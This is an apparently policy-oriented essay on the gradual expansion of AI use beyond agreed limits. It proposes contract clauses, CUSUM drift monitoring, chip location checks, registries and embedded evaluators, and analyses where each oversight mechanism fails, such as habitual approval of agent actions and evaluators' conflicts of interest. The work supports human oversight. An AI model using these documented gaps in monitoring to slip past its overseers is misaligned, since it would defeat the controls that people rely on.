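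Limits are harder to draft when they must also cover equivalent uses. The agency in section one got around a ban on detention recommendations by having the model produce scores and a spreadsheet apply the cutoff. Banning "any output that affects whom the Agency detains" would also ban translation, because an accurate translation of a confession affects whether officers detain the writer. A narrower ban on "scoring, ranking or selecting people, by the Model or by software that uses its output" would still cover the spreadsheet.

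### Forbidden until approved

If a contract only lists banned uses, its drafters have to foresee every harmful use, because everything else is allowed. Permitting only listed uses avoids this problem. It also makes gradual change more visible, because someone at the agency has to describe each new use and ask for it. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* similarly proposes letting companies review novel military uses of their AI and withdraw it from bad ones. Prior approval is stronger than a right to withdraw, because a seller would rarely withdraw over one small step.

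Someone still has to decide what counts as a new use. If every new prompt counts, the approver may receive hundreds of requests a month and sign them without reading them. If only a new "kind of task" counts, the agency can argue that ranking is a kind of summary and therefore not a new use. Listing the permitted documents, outputs and recipients helps, because a change to any of them is fairly easy to recognise.

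Delay is the most serious drawback for users with urgent work. The Pentagon's objection to calling a vendor during a missile attack applies to any approver who might not answer. A contract could allow an unlisted use for 72 hours in an emergency if the agency reports it immediately. The contract would also need to count these exceptions cumulatively, or the agency could declare a new emergency every three days.

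### Who may amend the limit

Someone who benefits from a wider limit shouldn't be able to widen it alone. Sweden's 2012 metadata law let police and security agencies authorise their own requests. The government wanted quick decisions and argued that courts were less suited to making them, because intelligence work had more of a "citizen perspective" than an adversarial side. Naarttijärvi suggests in Verfassungsblog that a court might simply have got in the way of the broad collection the government wanted. Prosecutors took over authorisation in 2019, which he called a step in the right direction, though he wasn't sure they were independent enough.

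The other party to a contract can't always be relied on to enforce its limits. A seller that charges by the request earns more from every new use, so it has a financial reason to approve it. A contract can require a second approval from an inspector who gains nothing from approving or refusing.

Splitting control works only if nobody can command both halves. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese identity system for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. One government agency knows who a person is and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so neither can identify an agent's owner alone. The paper, whose lead author works for a company that helps develop such infrastructure, concedes that a state able to compel both agencies can still do so. It argues that the split would at least leave a record in two places.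 An inspector who reports to an agency's director offers similarly limited protection, because the director could overrule the inspector but would probably have to do so in writing.

Outside approval slows good changes as well as bad ones. The outside approver may also know too little about the work to judge a request, and may come to depend on the agency for explanations.

### Permissions that expire

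If an approval has an expiry date, whoever wants access to continue has to make the case for it. The clause might read "Each approval ends after 12 months unless the Inspector renews it". If nobody makes that case, the approval ends without anyone having to object.

Expiry dates have worked unevenly in American surveillance law. They force a debate over renewal, but supporters of a power can use that debate to ask for more. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, with an expiry date, to let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 renewal also widened the range of companies that must assist. By contrast, an expanded power to obtain business records under the Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree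 on an extension.

A renewal test should compare current use with the original purpose, and the approver should be able to renew access on the old terms but not widen it at the same time. Expiry also makes planning difficult, because an agency that may lose a tool in 12 months has less reason to train staff to use it well. If the agency does come to depend on the tool, the approver will find it hard to refuse renewal.

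### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers call a limit a rule if its content is settled in advance, and a standard if someone must judge later what it requires. "No more than 10,000 names a month" is a rule, while "no disproportionate use of personal data" is a standard.

A party can check whether it complies with a rule before acting, but it can also design around the rule, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip. A standard is harder to design around because it can cover conduct that nobody predicted, but it can be reinterpreted, especially if the restricted party applies it first. The agency's lawyers would decide what was disproportionate long before a judge did, and each decision would become a precedent for the next. A standard therefore protects against evasion only if somebody independent applies it.

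Tax law combines the two. Most tax provisions are detailed rules, and advisers look for transactions that follow the wording but defeat its purpose. Many countries have added a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of such a transaction. Under Canada's version, a court asks whether the transaction produced a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer arranged it to get that benefit, and whether the result abuses the purpose of the provisions used.

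The Supreme Court of Canada applied this test in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). Canadian law restricts a company's use of old losses once someone else acquires control of it. Deans Knight had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. An investor made an agreement that gave it much of an owner's practical power but not legal voting control, so the wording of the restriction didn't cover the deal. The court ruled seven to one that the investor had obtained the functional equivalent of control and that the arrangement was abusive.

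Between 2005 and 2023 the court decided six cases under the anti-avoidance rule, and the government won four. The rule can therefore defeat well-designed schemes, but these cases are little evidence of how many schemes it deterred. Parliament evidently thought the rule too weak, because in 2024 it lowered the test for an avoidance purpose and added a penalty. The rule is also slow. Deans Knight made its arrangement in 2008 and 2009, and the final ruling came more than 13 years later.

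Britain tries to limit the uncertainty for honest taxpayers. Its rule applies only to an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and the tax authority must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. These limits protect taxpayers from an official who dislikes their choices, but they also leave moderately aggressive schemes outside the rule.

Export law has catch-all controls for a similar purpose. The EU publishes a long list of goods that need an export licence. Under its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, an unlisted item also needs a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for certain weapons or military uses. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether the item needs a licence. Most sellers can quickly tell from the list whether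 they need a licence, and the catch-all covers unlisted goods with a dangerous use, such as an ordinary pump bound for a nerve-agent factory.

It is hard to measure how often catch-all controls stop a dangerous sale, because few people record the orders that cautious exporters turn down. Their weakness is that they depend on what the seller knows. A seller in Munich may not know that a distributor abroad will resell its microchips. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, investigators kept finding ordinary Western electronics in Russian weapons. Governments responded with a common list of high-priority goods, evidently because they thought companies and customs officers needed named products to look for.

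A catch-all can also give officials too much discretion. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, for example, stretched a control on military intelligence to cover all foreign users. One remedy, suggested by the British panel, is to have someone outside the agency examine any unusual use of the broad power.

For AI limits, the best combination is probably a short list of precise rules and one broader clause against arrangements that have the same effect as breaking them. The broader clause should apply regardless of motive. The test in tax law is whether the purpose was to avoid tax, which suits deliberate circumvention. But the manager who asked for a ranking only wanted to save time, so a ban on arrangements "intended to avoid this contract" would not have covered the request.

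### The translation contract, redrafted

The original contract let the agency use the model "in support of the Agency's mission". A stronger version might read:

1. The Agency may use the Model only to translate the documents described in Annex A, signed on 1 March 2026. It may make no other use of the Model until the Seller and the Inspector approve that use in writing.
2. The Agency may not use the Model to score, rank or select individuals, or put the Model's output into other software that does so. This includes any arrangement with the same effect, whatever its purpose.
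3. Clause 2 also applies to later versions of the Model and to anyone who receives its output from the Agency. An approval under clause 1 applies only to the version that the Seller and the Inspector reviewed.
4. When they consider a new use, the Seller and the Inspector must compare it with Annex A and count every use they have already approved, including uses by contractors and partner agencies.
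5. Each approval ends after 12 months unless the Seller and the Inspector renew it. Clause 2 does not expire, and the parties may change it only with the consent of the legislature's oversight committee.

Annex A would list the types of document to be translated, such as letters, court papers and identity documents, and give a monthly volume. If the agreement permitted only "translation" without these details, the agency could go from translating a stack of letters to translating every message sent in a city without breaking its terms.

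| Year and use | "In support of the Agency's mission" | Redrafted contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Translation | Allowed | Allowed for documents in Annex A |
| 2. Summaries | Allowed | Forbidden until the Seller and the Inspector approve them |
| 3. Ranking of people | Allowed | Forbidden by clause 2 |
| 4. Recommendations to detain | Allowed | Forbidden by clause 2 |

The new wording makes the most difference in the second year. The manager must ask for permission, so the seller and the inspector learn that officers have stopped reading full translations. They might allow a small trial. If the manager then asks for "summaries with the most serious cases first", clause 2 applies, because putting the summaries in that order ranks people, even though the request doesn't call it ranking.

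The agency could still rank people without breaking the contract. It could buy a ranking tool from another seller and use it on documents translated by humans. A contract with one supplier can't prevent that, so the legislature would have to pass a law covering the agency's use of any ranking software. Officers could also read translations and rank people themselves, as they did before the agency had the model, and the contract rightly doesn't restrict this.

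The redrafted contract also blocks at least one use that most people would support. Suppose people in the agency's detention centres write to the staff in 30 languages, and the medical team wants the model to put letters that mention chest pain or suicidal thoughts at the top of the pile. This ranks individuals, so clause 2 forbids it, and neither the seller nor the inspector can approve it. The team would have to read the translations in the order they arrived, and someone might die before a nurse reached their letter.

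The parties could add an exception for medical care. But a list of detainees in distress would also be useful to an interrogator, so the exception would have to say that only medical staff may see it. Each added exception also gives the contract's users more grey areas to find. Still, including this one from the start would be better than weakening clause 2 for every kind of ranking, because the danger to detainees is foreseeable and the recipients are easy to name.

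### When a limit goes out of date

Fixed numerical thresholds become outdated quickly in AI. If a threshold starts at the size of the largest training run, and the largest runs keep growing fourfold each year, they will be 64 times the threshold after three years.

| Method | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The old limit stays | A review need not lead to a change |
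| Delegated amendment | The old limit stays | The official with the power can loosen the limit in small steps |
| Expiry | The limit ends | Deadlock can remove a safeguard |

A scheduled review requires someone to look at the number by a certain date. It takes little effort and keeps the decision with the original lawmakers, but they may be too slow or too divided to act.

Delegated amendment is faster because the legislature lets another body change the number. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold this way, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can object before a change takes effect. If the Commission compares each new threshold only with the last one, the moving baseline returns. A legislature can guard against that by capping the total change from the original threshold, or by requiring the Commission to explain how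 the new one serves the law's original purpose.

Lawmakers could also write the adjustment into the text, for example by raising the threshold fourfold every January. Nobody would have to decide on each increase, but the growth forecast might be wrong. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, after three years the threshold would be eight times the largest training run, and no model would be covered.

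Expiry forces a decision, but its effect depends on what expires. If legislators can't agree on renewal, the restricted party has to stop when a permission ends but is free to go ahead when a safeguard ends. A 1994 US law banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons for civilian use, but only for ten years. Congress didn't renew it, so the ban ended in September 2004 without its opponents having to win a vote to repeal it.

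If an AI law has an expiry date, anyone who prefers no limit at all only has to delay its replacement. A drafter can avoid that risk by setting a deadline for updating the threshold and keeping the old one in force until the new one takes effect. The drawback is that an outdated threshold still applies in the meantime, and a developer just above it may have good reason to challenge it.

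## Monitoring for gradual expansion

The redrafted contract limits the agency to the documents and monthly volume in Annex A, but these limits work only if someone notices when the agency exceeds them. Many alarms are designed to detect sudden jumps, but detecting slow growth requires regularly comparing current use with use on the day the limits took effect.

### What an alarm on large changes misses

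Suppose the agency translates about 1,000 documents a week when the contract begins, and the seller's software raises an alarm whenever a week's total is 30% above the previous week's. If use grows by 10 documents a week, the agency will be translating about 2,040 a week after two years without triggering the alarm, because no weekly rise will have exceeded 1%. The alarm's baseline rises with use, as it does in a contract that lets a customer expand by 10% at a time.

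To see this growth, the monitor needs a dated baseline, written at the start, that describes which documents the agency translated, what the model produced, who received the output, and how much the weekly totals varied. This record is hard to reconstruct once staff have left and the seller has replaced the model. The monitor also needs running totals from the baseline date, covering contractors and partner agencies as well as the agency's own offices.

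Exceptions need their own record, with the reason for each. Suppose a manager gets permission to use summaries because two translators are ill. The translators return in May, but officers are still using summaries in September. An inspector who can read the original reason will see that it no longer applies. Counting exceptions also helps, because an agency that has declared nine emergencies in a year probably has a staffing problem.

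### The cumulative-sum test

A running total rises even when nothing has changed, so the monitor needs a way to tell growth from chance. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small excesses over a baseline. In each period t, the monitor calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. The reading x_t is the distance from the baseline in standard deviations, a measure of how much readings normally vary. The monitor subtracts the allowance k each time so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. Because S can't fall below zero, a party can't use a few quiet months to offset later growth.

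At the agency, let the baseline be 1,000 documents a week and the standard deviation 100, with k = 0.25 and h = 8.

| Week | Documents | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1,020 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1,090 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 970 | -0.3 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1,080 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

If use settles at 1,050 documents a week, an increase of 0.5 standard deviations, CUSUM raises an alarm after about 29 weeks on average. An alarm triggered only by a single reading above 1,300 documents, 3 standard deviations above the baseline, takes about 161 weeks, just over three years. Both tests give a false alarm about once every 740 weeks when nothing has changed, so the comparison is fair. The CUSUM figures come from David Siegmund's approximation, and all the figures assume that readings are independent and normally distributed.

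CUSUM is slightly slower than the single-reading alarm to detect a large jump. If use suddenly rises by 300 documents a week, CUSUM takes about three weeks to detect it and the single-reading alarm takes about two. A monitor can run both tests, but this causes more false alarms.

The test also needs a fixed baseline. If use grows by 10 documents a week, and we ignore random variation, S passes 8 in week 15, when the agency translates 1,150 documents. If the monitor instead resets the baseline every week to the average of the previous four weeks, each reading is at most 25 documents above the baseline. This is no more than the allowance, so S stays at zero however long the growth continues.

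Real usage data rarely meet CUSUM's assumptions. Use falls during holidays and rises before deadlines. A large court case can keep it high for a month, so one busy week makes another more likely. CUSUM may then flag a temporary surge as lasting growth. Some weeks also include a single batch of several thousand documents, which would almost never occur under a normal distribution.

Errors in the baseline can greatly affect the test. If the monitor measures the baseline over only 25 weeks, the average could easily be wrong by 20 documents. If it is 20 too low, false alarms come about every 117 weeks instead of every 740. If it is 20 too high, the test takes about 63 weeks instead of 29 to detect the shift to 1,050. The monitor can reduce these problems by comparing each month with the same month in the baseline year and by trying different values of h on old data.

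A count of documents also can't show that the agency has moved from translating to ranking, since it may process the same number either way. The monitor would have to track other quantities, such as the share of outputs that list people's names. Each added series brings more false alarms, and with 20 independent series, a false alarm would occur about every 37 weeks.

### What each limit leaves visible

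How much of this a monitor can do depends on what the limit restricts and who operates the system.

| Limit | What a monitor could record | Who can see it in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations at each stage of training | The developer | Regulators rely on the developer's figures |
| Chip exports | Number of chips and their locations | Exporters, buyers, and Nvidia where its software runs | Location doesn't show who uses a chip |
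| Rented computing power | Each customer's owners and capacity | The data centre, and its supplier in part | No total across unrelated data centres |
| Approved users | Accounts and requests | The developer | The person behind a shared account |
| Contract terms | Requests, outputs and recipients | The customer, and the seller if it hosts the model | What the customer does with the output |
| Company policies | Versions, exceptions and test results | The company, and outsiders it admits | Unpublished exceptions |
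| Approved purposes | Versions and actual uses | The provider and the customer | New uses that need no change to the software |

### Locating chips

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delay. The method can show that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to Beijing, but it may not distinguish Malaysia from Singapore. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports demonstrations of the method on Nvidia's H100.

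As of early December 2026, no American law required such checks, though Congress was close to passing one. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The November draft also allowed facility inspections or statements by the companies themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company statement is much weaker evidence than a timed signal because a smuggler can sign a false one.

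The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option.

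The plan also faces a security objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access. A researcher soon found a major flaw in that chip. Reporting a location is far less intrusive than unlocking messages, but any software that communicates with an outside server gives attackers a new target.

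On 30 November, Nvidia took a partial step on its own initiative by announcing that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server sends operating data to a service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It works on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but cannot confirm that those chips are genuine.

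Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips, a sixth as many as the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia also promised physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties for customers that fail to comply.

These checks are best at detecting smuggling, which is already a breach. They would help with gradual expansion if the government used the data to keep a running total of the computing power in each country. Even then, a chip can stay in its approved building while the operator gives more and more of the chip's time to customers the limit was meant to exclude.

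### Identifying cloud customers

Under BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026, a supplier must ask whether a foreign data centre serves companies from China or other restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Not asking doesn't protect the supplier, because "knowledge" under export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and says the rule presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre withholds the information.

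The rule also covers companies that the direct customer is working for. If a start-up in Singapore rents chips to train a model for a company in Shanghai, the rule treats the access as being for the Shanghai company. Many monitoring schemes would record only the start-up.

Adding up a customer's chips across operators is harder. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H200s from each of four unrelated operators. Each operator keeps accurate records and stays below the limit of about 750 chips, but none can see that the company is renting 2,000 in total. BIS would need regular reports from all four to find out. Exporters' records would help an investigator only after the fact. The monthly reports that Katten describes cover only US-headquartered recipients in five countries.

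Governments that host the data centres could fill part of this gap. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Power use is a useful check on chip declarations, because an operator that declares 1,000 chips but uses enough power for 5,000 may have more chips than it declared.

### Registries and usage logs

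A registry can preserve a baseline that a company might otherwise lose or rewrite. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that governments require developers to register frontier models before deployment. Each entry would include the model's functions, its safety tests, and the compute used for training, retraining and later adjustments. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, and companies would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered.

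To catch erosion, the registry should keep every dated version of an entry. If a developer overwrites "translates documents" with "supports case decisions", the entry will be accurate but won't show that the use has changed. McKernon and colleagues also suggest reducing paperwork by letting developers maintain details only for the most capable models in each family. That is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but it could leave out a less capable version that someone has adapted for a sensitive use.

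Governments need a registry of uses to see what customers do with AI models, because a registry of models doesn't show this. Under a 2020 executive order, American civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the order exempts defence and national-security systems. Inventory entries also have to be specific. The agency in the example could truthfully enter "language support for case files" in all four years, while the model went from translating letters to recommending detention. Separate fields for the input, output and recipient would help, as they do in a contract.

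Usage logs are more detailed and are hard to falsify if the seller keeps them. But logs of the agency's requests would also contain detainees' letters and medical details, which creates a privacy problem. The seller can avoid storing most of this by sorting each request into a category, adding it to a count and then deleting the text. It has to keep the counts for as long as the limit lasts, because a company that deletes everything after 30 days can't compare this year's use with last year's.

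Sorting requests this way requires good categories. If the seller's software has no category for ranking, it may count rankings as summaries. An inspector should therefore be able to read a small random sample of requests, under the same confidentiality rules as the agency's staff.

### Whether repeated approval remains a check

Requiring approval for each new use helps only while the approver reads the requests. Evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

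Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API, using a tool designed to protect users' privacy. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. The increase was gradual, and the paper describes it as a steady accumulation of trust.

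Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time versus 5% for people with around ten sessions. Many had apparently stopped checking each action beforehand and stepped in when something looked wrong. For software work, this approach may be a better use of their attention.

The approval figures cover all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The sample is large, but it covers only a few months' use of one product, and Anthropic studied its own customers. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that experience changed anyone's behaviour. Some may have changed a default setting only because it annoyed them. The figures don't show whether automatic approval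 led to more mistakes.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. Most requests may deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless.

Unlike a programmer, an inspector who reviews an agency's new uses gains nothing from a faster approval and may have to answer for a bad one. But the study gives some reason to doubt that an approval process will stay as careful as it was in its first month. The agency could measure this by adding a few test requests that the inspector ought to refuse and recording how many are approved. It could also limit the number of requests so that the inspector can read each one properly.

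When AI access expands gradually, stepping in when something looks wrong is a poor substitute for prior approval. People step in only if they notice something unusual, and each new use looks much like the last.

### Embedded evaluators

Company policies are the hardest limits for outsiders to monitor, because the evidence is inside the company. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports it.

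In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match this. Anthropic began on 15 October with six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They received company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

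METR is the only evaluator at this level. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. A reader who sees that "independent evaluators" reviewed a model therefore needs to know which tier those evaluators were in.

Evaluators who stay for years, rather than running a single test, could keep each version of a safety policy, count the exceptions that managers grant, and compare the pass marks for successive models. For example, they could have examined whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6 Astra as it later did to GPT-6.1 Astra. METR can watch how Anthropic treats its own limits, but Anthropic doesn't let it see customer data, so it can't tell whether an agency has moved from using a model for translation to using it for ranking.

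OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI said it was honouring the White House accord, a separate voluntary agreement from late September, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may have done everything it agreed to in the accord, but it has done less than Altman promised 65 days before the signing. It called this a first phase and could still expand the access.

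Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less, so an access agreement should state what staff may share.

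### Who pays the monitor

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

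Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee if it displeased Anthropic. It might therefore accept each small loosening of a safeguard, just as an affected party stays silent when objecting would hurt it more than any single step. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, and Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. But the non-profits are small, and donors can have interests too. If developers paid a levy into a fund that a regulator distributes, they would pay for evaluations without choosing who gets the money.

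### Monitoring classified work

Secrecy prevents most outside monitoring, and even a supplier with cleared staff, such as OpenAI, may see only part of the work. Inspectors inside the government can see more, but the public has to trust what they report.

Publishing totals can help outsiders notice gradual expansion without revealing individual operations. Every year, American intelligence officials release the estimated number of foreign targets under Section 702, a surveillance power that Congress has repeatedly renewed. There were about 89,000 targets in 2013 and about 246,000 in 2022, an average rise of roughly 12% a year. Anyone can compare the latest figure with the first, and legislators can ask for an explanation before the next renewal. The totals don't show whether the growth was justified, since threats may have grown as well. A military command could similarly publish how many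 approved uses it has for a model and how many exceptions it granted that year.

### What follows an alarm

Monitoring achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. METR can publish a critical report about Anthropic but can't stop a release. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. The Chip Security Act has a similar gap, because it would help officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

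The remote-access rule handles missing information better. According to National Law Review, if a data centre won't identify its customers, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping the chips. Missing information therefore delays the party that wants to expand.

A contract can use the same principle. When the CUSUM test raises an alarm, the agency might have 14 days to explain the increase to the inspector in writing. If it doesn't, or if the inspector rejects the explanation, the agency would have to return to 1,000 documents a week until the seller and the inspector approve a higher limit. Cutting off the model immediately would be a mistake, because some alarms will be false and officers would lose their translations because of a busy month.
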